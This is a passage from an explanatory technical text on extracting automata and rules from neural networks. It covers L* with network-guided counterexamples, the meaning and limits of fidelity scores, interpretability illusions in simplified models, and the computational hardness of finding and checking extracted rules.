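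L* now has to find out where the automaton went wrong. The automaton treats aa as equivalent to a. If L* replaces the first two symbols of aaa with a single a, the string becomes aa and the answer changes from accept to reject. So aa and a lead to different states, and the remaining symbol, a, is the suffix that separates them. For long counterexamples, Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, describe how a binary search due to Rivest and Schapire finds such a suffix, which takes about ten queries for a string of 1,000 symbols. With a as a second column, aa becomes a state of its own:

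| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by a | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | state |
| a | reject | reject | state |
| aa | reject | accept | state |
| b | accept | reject | same as ε |
| ab | reject | reject | same as a |
| aaa | accept | reject | same as ε |
| aab | reject | accept | same as aa |

The new automaton has three states and is correct. L* needed two equivalence queries and the answers for 11 different strings. In general, the number of different rows can't exceed the number of states in the smallest correct DFA, and each counterexample adds at least one row. A language that needs n states therefore takes at most n equivalence queries.

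Choosing the strings gives a learner an advantage. In *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) studied learners that can only measure averages over random strings. They constructed automata for which the number of measurements, or the precision they require, grows faster than any power of the number of states. These automata have no accepting states, and the task is to predict the final state. When L* can use both types of query, its work grows only polynomially.

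### Using the network's states to find counterexamples

A network can answer membership queries directly, but equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for some kinds of networks and automata, no algorithm can always decide whether the two are equivalent.

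Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for counterexamples with the help of the network's internal states. They build a second automaton by dividing the state space into cells, as Omlin and Giles do, but they start with a single cell and split it only when necessary. The algorithm explores this cell automaton and the one proposed by L* side by side, feeding the same strings to both and to the network. It stops when it finds one of two kinds of conflict:

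- **The network and the L* automaton disagree about a string.** This string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its automaton.
- **Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* automaton.** Some suffix makes the L* automaton treat the two strings differently, so the algorithm adds that suffix to both and asks the network. If the network disagrees with L* about either result, this gives a counterexample. If the network agrees with L*, the cell was too coarse, and the algorithm splits it.

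The algorithm splits a cell by training a support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary around one hidden state and leaves a wide margin to the others. Each split adds only one cell, so the number of hidden units does not determine the number of cells. By contrast, dividing the range of each unit into even two intervals gives about 10¹⁵ cells for 50 units.

Such cautious splitting can end the search too early. In the example network, the strings ε and a are initially in the same cell but belong to different states of the first, incorrect L* automaton. The network also treats them differently, so the algorithm splits the cell. After the split, aa may well end up in the same cell as a, because its hidden values, (0.8, 0.9), are closer to those after a, (0.9, 0.1), than to the starting values, (0.1, 0.3). The algorithm explores each cell only from the first hidden state that reached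 it, so in that case it would never try aaa and would accept the wrong automaton.

Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by making the first split much finer. They cut the space halfway between the conflicting states along each of the hidden units that differ most, of which they used ten in their experiments. The example has only two units, which are cut at 0.5 and 0.2. The values after a and aa now fall into different cells, so the algorithm then tries aaa and finds the counterexample. Weiss and colleagues also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start, so that the search does not end with a one-state automaton.

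The method is eclectic, because L* uses only the network's outputs while the search for counterexamples uses its hidden states. A poor partition of the hidden states can make the search miss a counterexample, but it cannot add false states to the final automaton, since L* creates a state only when the network's outputs require one. However, the two automata can match each other and both differ from the network, so a finished run does not prove that the extracted automaton is equivalent to the network.

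### How well does it work on regular languages?

Weiss and colleagues tested GRUs and LSTMs, two types of recurrent network then in wide use. They trained one GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages, and their method extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. The networks had far more hidden units than Blair and Pollack's, and each was trained on between 613 and 3,511 strings. The method may stop before it finds a rare or very long counterexample, so the result does not show that the networks computed regular languages exactly.

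They also trained 54 networks on random languages that needed five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton recognized exactly the language the network was trained on. (According to the paper, extraction also finished in these 36 cases, but its table shows only 32 runs finishing within the limit.) Most of the remaining automata were also highly faithful, including on strings of 1,000 symbols. One run ended too early with a two-state automaton for a five-state language, and average fidelity in its group of three fell to about 93%.

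Extraction that divided every unit's range in two, as in the 1996 method, did not finish on any of these networks. For LSTMs with 50 units per layer and five-state languages, it had found about 3,100 states after 50 seconds. These incomplete automata gave an answer for only 31% of ten-symbol strings and for no 50-symbol strings. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the automata often had more than 60,000 states, although they were usually right about the strings they covered.

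### Networks that had passed their tests

The method also exposed networks that only seemed to have learned their language. Weiss and colleagues trained three networks on simple regular languages until they classified all their training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Extraction then turned up short strings that the networks wrongly accepted:

| Task | Training strings | A string wrongly accepted | Size of the last automaton |
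|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 states |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 states |
| Lists in the JSON data format | 20,000 | [S, | 441 states |

The email network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", although neither contains an @. The algorithm found each in less than four seconds, while random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than the one supplied at the start.

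The test strings probably missed these errors because they came from the same source as the training strings. For emails, Weiss and colleagues generated valid addresses and changed up to nine characters to make invalid ones. Strings unlike either kind were rare in both sets, so the network could classify them either way without losing accuracy.

An extracted automaton can be short, readable and consistent with every training and test string, yet still misdescribe the network. For the network for ordered digits, L* proposed such an automaton after 9.5 seconds, and it was correct for the intended language. The search took another 85 seconds to find "aca11", which showed that the network had learned a different language.

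The final automata for ordered digits and JSON lists agreed with their networks on the entire training sets and on almost all random strings, but an automaton with 118 or 441 states is hard to understand. The final email automaton was also large, and its results on the training strings were close to random. A faithful extraction method produces a complicated automaton when the network has learned a complicated function. In these cases, the counterexamples were more useful to a reader than the automata.

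### What if the language is not regular?

No DFA can recognize all strings with correctly matched parentheses, because it would have to count how many are open and that number has no limit. It can only handle nesting up to some fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language, using the 26 letters as well as the parentheses and nesting up to depth 11. They then ran L* for 400 seconds with two ways of answering equivalence queries:

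| Network | Source of counterexamples | Greatest depth handled correctly | Fidelity on the training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | network's states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | network's states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

At first, each counterexample led to an automaton that could handle one more level of nesting. A reader can recognize the general rule from this series, even though no single automaton expresses it. Eventually the GRU accepted a string with unmatched parentheses, and the next automaton was no longer correct for any depth. So the network had not learned the full language either, although it classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly. Clustering the states with k-means, using as many as 100 clusters, produced only automata that roughly approximated nesting to depth 3 and also accepted some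 unbalanced strings.

DFAs also cannot describe networks that give each string a probability instead of a yes or no. Weighted automata can, because they attach numbers to their transitions and combine them along the path a string takes. In work first released in 2019, Takamasa Okudono and colleagues extended the approach of Weiss and colleagues to weighted automata. They used regression to fit a function from the network's hidden states to the states of the proposed automaton, and looked for counterexamples where the two did not match.

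### What can random sampling guarantee?

Random strings are a poor source of counterexamples, but they can support a statistical guarantee. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared equivalence queries with learning from random examples, where the aim is to be approximately right with high probability. Suppose an automaton disagrees with the network on a share ε of the strings from some random source. The chance that n strings from this source reveal no disagreement is

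(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1%, this falls below 5% once n reaches 2,995. A worse automaton would therefore usually disagree with the network on at least one of that many random strings. However, L* may propose many automata, and each could pass by luck. One solution is to halve the permitted chance of error for each new proposal, starting at 2.5%, which keeps the total below 5%. Each proposal then needs about 693 more strings than the one before, so the tenth needs roughly 9,900.

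The guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but it covers only strings from the chosen source. Deeply nested parentheses almost never occur in random strings, so an automaton that handles only two or three levels can easily pass the test. The automata that Weiss and colleagues obtained with random sampling disagreed with the GRU on about 13% of the training strings, which contained much deeper nesting, and with the LSTM on about 6%.

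## What does a fidelity score show?

Automata built from random samples can agree with a network on nearly all random strings and still fail on deeply nested parentheses. Neither result is the "true" fidelity, because fidelity is always an average over the inputs someone chose to test. If those inputs come from a distribution D, then

fidelity on D = probability that R(x) = N(x) when x comes from D,

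where R(x) is the answer of the rules and N(x) the answer of the network.

Craven's five-input unit shows how much D can matter. With one of its three rules missing, the other two have a fidelity of about 94% if all 32 inputs are equally common. But in a population where half the cases are inputs that only the missing rule covers, their fidelity is 50%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes this choice in its definition of an interpretability task, which consists of a distribution of questions, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, likewise ties each score to a particular dataset and claim. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts measured fidelity with "faithful surrogates", which must match the original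 model on every input in a domain. Showing that they do requires a proof, which quickly becomes computationally demanding.

Fidelity is also harder to interpret when the rules don't cover every input. If rules cover 80% of inputs and match the network on 99% of those, they give the network's answer on only about 79% of all inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore list coverage, which they call completeness, as a separate measure of quality.

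### What can a sample prove?

The statistical guarantee for automata applies to any set of rules. If the rules disagree with the network on a share ε of the distribution, the chance that n independent test inputs all show agreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If the outputs match on all of 100 test inputs, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 3%. With 1,000 inputs, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Drug regulators use the same "rule of 3" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limits are much weaker because subgroups contain fewer inputs. If 20 of 1,000 test patients are children and the outputs match for all of them, the limit on disagreement among children is only about 15%.

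The bound assumes that nobody used the test inputs to build or choose the rules. If someone tries 20 rule sets, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Imperfect scores are uncertain too. A score of 95% on 100 inputs is compatible with a true fidelity between about 89% and 98%.

Even a valid bound gives little information about rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The rules could be wrong about every input of that kind and the bound would still hold.

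Such inputs may also become common later. Suppose the rules fail only on a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the test distribution but 20% of inputs in deployment. Their fidelity would fall from 99.9% to 80%. A larger sample from the original distribution would only give a more precise estimate of the first figure.

### Agreement on the network's errors

Most test inputs are usually easy, and two models that both get them right will agree on them even if they have nothing else in common. If a network and a rule set are each 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 90% of inputs, because each is wrong on only 5%. Rules learned from the data without any access to the network could reach this score. A fidelity of 92% would then be weak evidence that the rules describe this network.

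Splitting the score makes the problem visible. If the network's accuracy is a, then

fidelity = a × (agreement where the network is right) + (1 − a) × (agreement where it is wrong).

If a network is 95% accurate, rules that match 99% of its correct answers but only 20% of its errors still have a fidelity of about 95%. MofN's rules for promoters similarly matched only 10% of the network's errors on its training examples.

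Agreement on errors is therefore a harder test, but it needs far more data. A network with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 inputs. If the rules reproduce 40 of them, the true share of errors they reproduce could be from about 66% to 90%.

### Agreement over whole sequences

Small disagreements add up when a model gives many answers in a row. If a program and a language model agree on 99.9% of tokens, and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree throughout a text of 1,000 tokens is

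0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To agree throughout 95% of such texts, they would have to agree on about 99.995% of tokens.

Disagreements are unlikely to be independent in practice, and the score per token doesn't measure how they are spread across texts. 99.9% of texts could match completely if all the disagreements fell in a few texts that the program got entirely wrong, but none would match if every text contained exactly one disagreement.

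The score also depends on which text each model continues. A tester can give both models the same text at every step and compare only the next token. If each model continues its own output, one disagreement leaves them with different texts, and later answers may diverge further. The same-text comparison does not measure this divergence. The score for Craven's elevator tree has the same limitation, since it covers only situations that the network's own decisions produced.

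### Explaining a network or replacing it

Higher fidelity can make the extracted rules less accurate. Zhou points out that when the network gets an input wrong, rules that copy its answer lose accuracy, while rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It had already come up in an algorithm that Zhou and two colleagues published in 2003. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The three researchers had not addressed which was preferable.

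Zhou argues that the choice between fidelity and accuracy depends on what the rules are for. People who extract rules *using* a network want a classifier that is both accurate and readable, so they should ignore fidelity and choose the more accurate rules. People who extract rules *for* a network want to understand how it works, so they should ignore accuracy. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable for this second purpose because they can't show how the network actually works.

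The rules' accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If a network is 90% accurate and the rules have 98% fidelity, the rules must be between 88% and 92% accurate.

Accuracy is still useful for explaining a network, despite Zhou's advice. With two classes, comparing accuracy with fidelity shows how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce, as in the calculations for TREPAN.

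The two goals diverged in a recent experiment, although it started from a readable equation instead of a network. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) fitted equations to four financial datasets and simplified them step by step. One simplification drops the less important features and keeps the direction of each remaining effect (for instance, that a low last payment points to default) but not its strength.

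On one credit default dataset, this rule found defaulters as well as the full equation did, scoring 0.381 to the equation's 0.380 on a measure where guessing scores 0.221 and a perfect model scores 1. But the two ranked customers differently, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). A lender could therefore use the simpler rule to predict defaults just as well, but anyone using it to explain the equation's decisions would get the order of many customers wrong.

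*Faithful to What?* (2025) measures how much of the variation in a network's output a linear model can reproduce. It warns that a simple model may match the network closely and still miss the structure in the data that matters for the task.

### What do rule counts miss?

A count of rules and conditions does not show whether every condition is necessary. In the decision tree for Craven's unit, for example, one path reads "x₁ is true, x₂ is true, x₃ is false and x₅ is false, so the unit is on". The third condition is unnecessary, because when the other three hold, the unit is on whether x₃ is true or false. A reader who takes the path as an explanation would wrongly conclude that x₃ had to be false.

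*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that there is no limit to how redundant such paths can be. It also discusses decision lists, in which a rule applies only if all earlier rules have failed, so even a short tenth rule depends on the nine before it. Finding a minimal set of features that guarantees a list's answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In unordered sets, two rules can apply to the same input and give different answers. The paper reports such defects in models produced by well-known software.

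Counts also don't reflect what the conditions are about. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues tested whether this matters to readers. They modified TREPAN to prefer features linked to more general concepts in an ontology, a formal description of how a field's concepts are related. They then used the original and modified versions to extract trees from two networks, one for loan applications and one for heart disease.

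The two versions' trees were almost equally faithful (92.8% and 92.6% for loans, 89.2% and 88.2% for heart disease) and similar in structural complexity. In an online study, 63 volunteers used trees of three sizes to classify a case and to judge statements such as whether education could affect a loan decision. They also had to say what a person could change to get a different outcome:

| Task | Original TREPAN: correct answers / average time | With ontology: correct answers / average time |
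|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% / 43 s | 94% / 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% / 28 s | 90% / 21 s |
| Change the outcome | 49% / 117 s | 67% / 58 s |

Readers also made more mistakes with larger, more complex trees in the first two tasks, but the ontology helped even after the analysis controlled for complexity. The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 had doctorates, so other readers might find the trees harder.

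These results can reverse a ranking of trees by fidelity. Averaged over the two subjects, the original trees matched the networks on about 91% of cases and the modified ones on about 90%. But readers who use a tree to predict a network's answer can also misread the tree. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, their predictions would match the network about 80% of the time with the original trees and 86% with the modified ones.

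Readers also prefer different forms. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people the same models as a shortened equation, a directional rule and two kinds of point score. The 14 respondents who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and point scores in 29%. The 20 AI researchers without that background chose point scores in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Neither group knew how well each form predicted. On the loan data, the point scores predicted far worse, at about 0.3, compared with 0.64 for the directional rule and 0.89 for the shortened equation.

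### Different rules with the same fidelity

Reporting fidelity together with size at least shows whether a high score required too many rules to read. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports both for graph neural networks. These networks classify each node of a graph, such as an article in a citation network, using its own features and those of nodes up to two links away.

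Their method, AXSGC, first computes an explanation for each node: a minimal set of features, on that node or nearby ones, that is enough to fix the network's answer. It then trains a decision tree to predict the answer from which features appear in the explanation and how far away they are. Cavalcante and Rocha compared this with an earlier method, LogicXGNN, and gave both trees the same maximum depth:

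| Dataset | AXSGC: fidelity / rules / conditions per rule | LogicXGNN: fidelity / rules / conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% / 6 / 2.50 | 100% / 4 / 1.75 |
| Cora | 90.7% / 77 / 8.05 | 78.6% / 318 / 9.41 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% / 72 / 9.49 | 76.6% / 445 / 9.64 |
| PubMed | 99.9% / 31 / 4.21 | 69.7% / 153 / 7.62 |

On the three larger datasets, AXSGC was more faithful than LogicXGNN and used far fewer rules. Its lead on PubMed was 30.2 percentage points (the paper reports this as 30.2%). AXSGC's ten broadest rules covered between 80% and 99% of the nodes, compared with 20% to 53% for LogicXGNN's.

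However, the comparison makes AXSGC look better than it is. Each condition asks whether a feature appears in a node's explanation, and computing that explanation requires the network's weights and its answer, so the conditions contain information about the answer that the rules are supposed to predict. The conditions are also harder to check than you would expect from their number, because half of the explanations for PubMed contain at least 292 items.

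On BAShapes, two different rule sets have perfect fidelity, so the score can't show which is closer to how the network works. This also happens when two features always occur together. If every patient in a test set has either both a fever and a cough or neither, a rule that checks for fever will have the same fidelity as an otherwise identical rule that checks for a cough. Telling the rules apart would require a patient with only one of the symptoms.

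Networks can also produce matching outputs through different internal steps. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) studies networks that learn a separate curve for each connection. A standard network of this kind learned to compute sin(x)/x accurately, but none of its active curves resembled a short formula. A network trained to favor simple formulas recovered the expected parts. Bagrow and Bongard call the share of active curves that short formulas can approximate "symbolic fidelity", which differs from fidelity in rule extraction. They note that a network with a perfect score can still have a cumbersome overall expression.

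A circuit is a part of a language model that researchers isolate to explain a behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a small circuit may match the full model on one input by coincidence. Adding more of the model's connections can worsen the match on that input while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall. *Surrogate Fidelity* therefore proposes increasingly strict tests, starting with agreement between outputs, then between the effects of interventions, and finally between internal mechanisms.

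### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how changing the inputs affects fidelity. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of matched brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

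To find that opening bracket, the second layer uses attention. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers, and pays most attention to the positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- they kept only the few directions in which keys and queries vary most;
- they replaced each key and query with the centre of its cluster, much as in extracting automata from recurrent networks;
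- they gave all the attention to the best-matching position.

The first two simplifications depend on data, and Friedman and colleagues fitted them to 1,000 training sequences.

The simplified model with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. On strings with deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate, and a simplified version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Judging the original by its simplified versions would therefore underestimate its accuracy on strings with new patterns or deeper nesting.

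By contrast, the third simplification was faithful to the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

The first simplification probably fails because the main directions capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That may be enough for easy strings. Directions that help distinguish greater depths may vary little in the training data, so the simplification drops them.

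Unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation. The strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than typical training strings. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, nearly all its patterns were new, and the results were almost the same as on long strings with new patterns. The near-perfect score therefore came from a set of short strings and did not hold even for strings from the training distribution.

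They repeated the test with larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer) at a time and counted how often the simplified model's prediction matched the original's when the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. Agreement was also lower when the original model was wrong.

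Fidelity did not visibly drop on more deeply nested Java code or when models had to use the command "jump" in new combinations, and it dropped slightly on longer commands. All the models were small, and each test simplified a single component, so the results do not show how large the gap would be for a complete set of rules extracted from a large language model.

Later work has found similar failures in other tools. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studied new combinations of known concepts. In its toy example, the first concept occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third never occur together in training. A classifier for the first concept can score well by relying partly on signs of the second, but fail when the first and third occur together. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal values as combinations of a few learned features, also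 failed to reconstruct that combination. A slower method that solves for the features separately for each input succeeded, so the necessary information was present. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that the training objective of sparse autoencoders does not guarantee how their features behave on new kinds of input.

Results for circuits are harder to interpret. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one version of a task and tested them on others. In one comparison on the language model GPT-2, a circuit found with sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. But a circuit found with the three-person sentences did even worse on them, at −0.85, so the first circuit's low score there can't be due only to the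 change of inputs.

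## Why does rule extraction scale badly?

An exact set of rules would match the network on every input, so its fidelity would not depend on which inputs someone tested. Getting such a set can be difficult in three ways. An algorithm has to find the rules, the rules have to be short enough to write down and read, and someone has to check that they hold for the whole network. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. TREPAN, for example, builds its trees quickly and lets the user limit their size, but it compares them with the network only on a sample of inputs.

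### Finding the rules

With n true-or-false inputs there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctive rules, because each input can appear as a condition, appear negated or be absent. Ten inputs give 59,049 rules, and 50 give about 7 × 10²³. The signs of the weights reduce the number of possible rules to 2ⁿ for a single unit, but not for a network with hidden layers.

Early methods therefore considered only rules with at most k conditions. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n, the number of these rules is

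C(n, 0) × 2⁰ + C(n, 1) × 2¹ + … + C(n, k) × 2ᵏ.

With 50 inputs and a limit of four conditions per rule, there are about 3.8 million possible rules, which a computer can test. As Craven points out, the number grows exponentially with this limit. A limit of eight conditions allows about 150 billion rules.

A search that limits the number of conditions per rule misses every rule with more conditions than the limit, which may be all of them. All the rules for Craven's five-input unit have three conditions, so a search limited to two would find none, as if the unit never turned on.

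Craven describes a method by Sethi and Yoo (1994) that also saves work, by using the sizes of a unit's weights to order the search. In the five-input unit, x₁ has the largest weight, so if x₁ alone cannot turn the unit on, no other single input can, and the search can skip them all. The number of rules the search visits can still grow exponentially. Alexander and Mozer (1995) avoided this growth by looking for the best M-of-N rule for each unit, which requires checking only about n² candidates. But their method assumes that each unit is roughly on or off and has a meaning of its own.

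For TREPAN, Craven calculates that the time to expand one node grows at most in proportion to

m²n³v²,

where m is the number of inputs in the node's sample, n is the number of features and v is the largest number of values any feature can take. Doubling the number of features could multiply the work by eight, which is usually manageable. This is the cost of one node, however, and Craven treats the number of nodes as fixed because the user sets it. If a faithful tree needs a million nodes, fast expansion is little help.

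Most of these methods came with experiments but no general theory. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) named the lack of a consistent theoretical basis as a central problem for the field. One of them, Mostefa Golea, had published theoretical results in 1996. According to Zhou's summary, the main finding was that in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, and so is learning rules directly from data. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Having a trained network therefore does not make finding rules easy in general.

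### Writing them down

Suppose a network answers yes when at least 6 of its 11 input features are true. One M-of-N rule describes it, but the smallest equivalent set of conjunctive rules has C(11, 6) = 462. A valid rule that covers an input with exactly six true features must require all six, because otherwise it would also cover an input with only five. Each set of six features therefore needs its own rule. With 21 features and a threshold of 11, the number rises to 352,716.

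Parity is worse. Here the network answers yes when an odd number of inputs are true, so changing any single input changes the answer. A valid conjunctive rule must then mention all n inputs, which means that it covers only one case. Half of the 2ⁿ cases are yes, so the list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, or 1,024 for 11 inputs. Other languages give very different sizes:

| Network's answer is yes if | Conjunctive rules | Tree with one input per test | Rules with M-of-N conditions | DFA that reads the inputs in order |
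|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 6 of 11 inputs are true | 462 | 923 tests | 1 | 7 states |
| an odd number of 11 inputs are true | 1,024 | 2,047 tests | 6 | 2 states |

(The six rules for parity cover exactly 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 true inputs. "Exactly 3" takes two M-of-N conditions: at least 3 inputs are true, and at least 8 are false.)

The choice of language can therefore matter more than the choice of extraction algorithm, but only when the language suits the pattern the network has learned. No language can describe most functions briefly, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs and far fewer short descriptions. With 30 inputs, most of these functions need about a billion bits in any language.

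A trained network is a special case because its weights are already a fairly short description of its function, though possibly one that nobody can read. For example, a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each takes up only 32,000 bits.

A larger network can also yield more rules even if it has learned nothing more complicated. Craven observes that this tends to happen with methods that describe every hidden unit.

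*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, by Adrian Wurm, proves a stricter limit for ReLU networks that output a number. If each rule only places the output in some range when the input meets certain conditions, no finite set of rules determines the output exactly, unless the output is the same for every input. The proof uses a small box of inputs in which the output varies but each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Replacing some outputs in the box with others that already occur there gives a different function that still obeys every rule. Rules that contain formulas, such as "the output is 3 plus the size score", are not subject to this limit.

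### Checking a rule against the network

Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that a rule holds, but it sometimes fails on valid rules. In September 2025, Wurm proved that deciding whether such a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means that no method can be both always right and always fast, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

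NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Any setting that works is the proof. In co-NP, a "no" answer has such a proof. Rule checking is in co-NP because a single counterexample refutes a rule. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

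With real-valued inputs, a counterexample might need very many digits. Wurm's proof that a rule fails therefore records which ReLU units are on and which of the rule's conditions hold. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a matching counterexample or show that none exists. Finding the right pattern of units is hard because 50 units have about 10¹⁵ patterns.

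To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, Wurm turns a formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Let clip(z) be z cut off at 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. The network then works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input x. One value, clip(2x − 1), stands for "true" and is positive only when x is above 0.5. Another, clip(1 − 2x), stands for "false" and is positive only when x is below 0.5.
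2. For each clause, the network adds the three matching values and clips the sum.
3. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)), so it reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". For the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃), three inputs give these values:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | First clause | Second clause | Output |
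|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last input satisfies the formula and breaks the rule. Fractional inputs cannot break the rule if the formula is unsatisfiable. If the output is 1, every clause contains at least one positive value, and the "true" and "false" values of a variable are never both positive. Making each variable true if its "true" value is positive, and false otherwise, therefore satisfies the formula. So the rule holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and a fast rule checker would also decide satisfiability quickly.

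The same network shows why exact extraction is hard. If its inputs are restricted to 0 and 1 and an output of 1 counts as yes, an exact list of rules for yes is empty when the formula has no solution. An algorithm that always found exact rules, and finished quickly whenever the list was short, could therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

A false rule can pass a test on randomly sampled inputs. If a formula with 50 Boolean variables has one solution, the rule "the answer is always no" is wrong on one of about 10¹⁵ inputs, so its measured fidelity on a random sample would almost certainly be 100%.

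Wurm proves the same result for M-of-N rules, for rules whose conditions use weighted sums, and for networks of threshold units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Checking whether a set of rules contradicts itself can be this hard even without comparing the rules to a network.

Some questions about a classifier become easier to answer once its rules are in a suitable form. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies nine questions that a user might ask, such as how many inputs belong to a class, or whether raising an applicant's income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. All nine have fast algorithms for decision trees, but none does for lists of conjunctive rules, decision lists or Boolean neural networks unless P = NP, the technical name for the condition above.

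The difference comes from overlap between rules. Each of the three rules for Craven's unit covers 4 of the 32 inputs, but together they cover only 8 because some inputs satisfy more than one rule. In a tree, every input follows exactly one path, so the same 8 inputs are divided among paths to "on" that cover 4, 2 and 2. The result applies to trees that test one input variable at a time, which excludes TREPAN's M-of-N tests. A user may therefore have to choose between one M-of-N rule that is easy to read and a tree with 923 tests that is easy for a computer to analyse.

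### How much can queries reveal?

Pedagogical methods cannot see which units are on, so what they learn depends on which queries they make. With many inputs, random queries reveal little. If a network outputs yes only when 20 particular conditions hold, about one random input in a million meets them all. If the rule is "at least 80 of 100 inputs are true", about one in 1.8 billion meets it. In both cases, thousands of random queries would probably return only no, as they would for a network that never outputs yes.

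Once the learner has one example that the network classifies as yes, it can easily find the first rule by changing one input at a time and querying the network again. The output changes only for the inputs that matter, so 100 queries are enough for 100 inputs. Training data can supply the example, which is a good reason to choose queries near real cases, as TREPAN does. This method is less reliable when there are several rules, because changing an input may break one rule while another still produces a yes.

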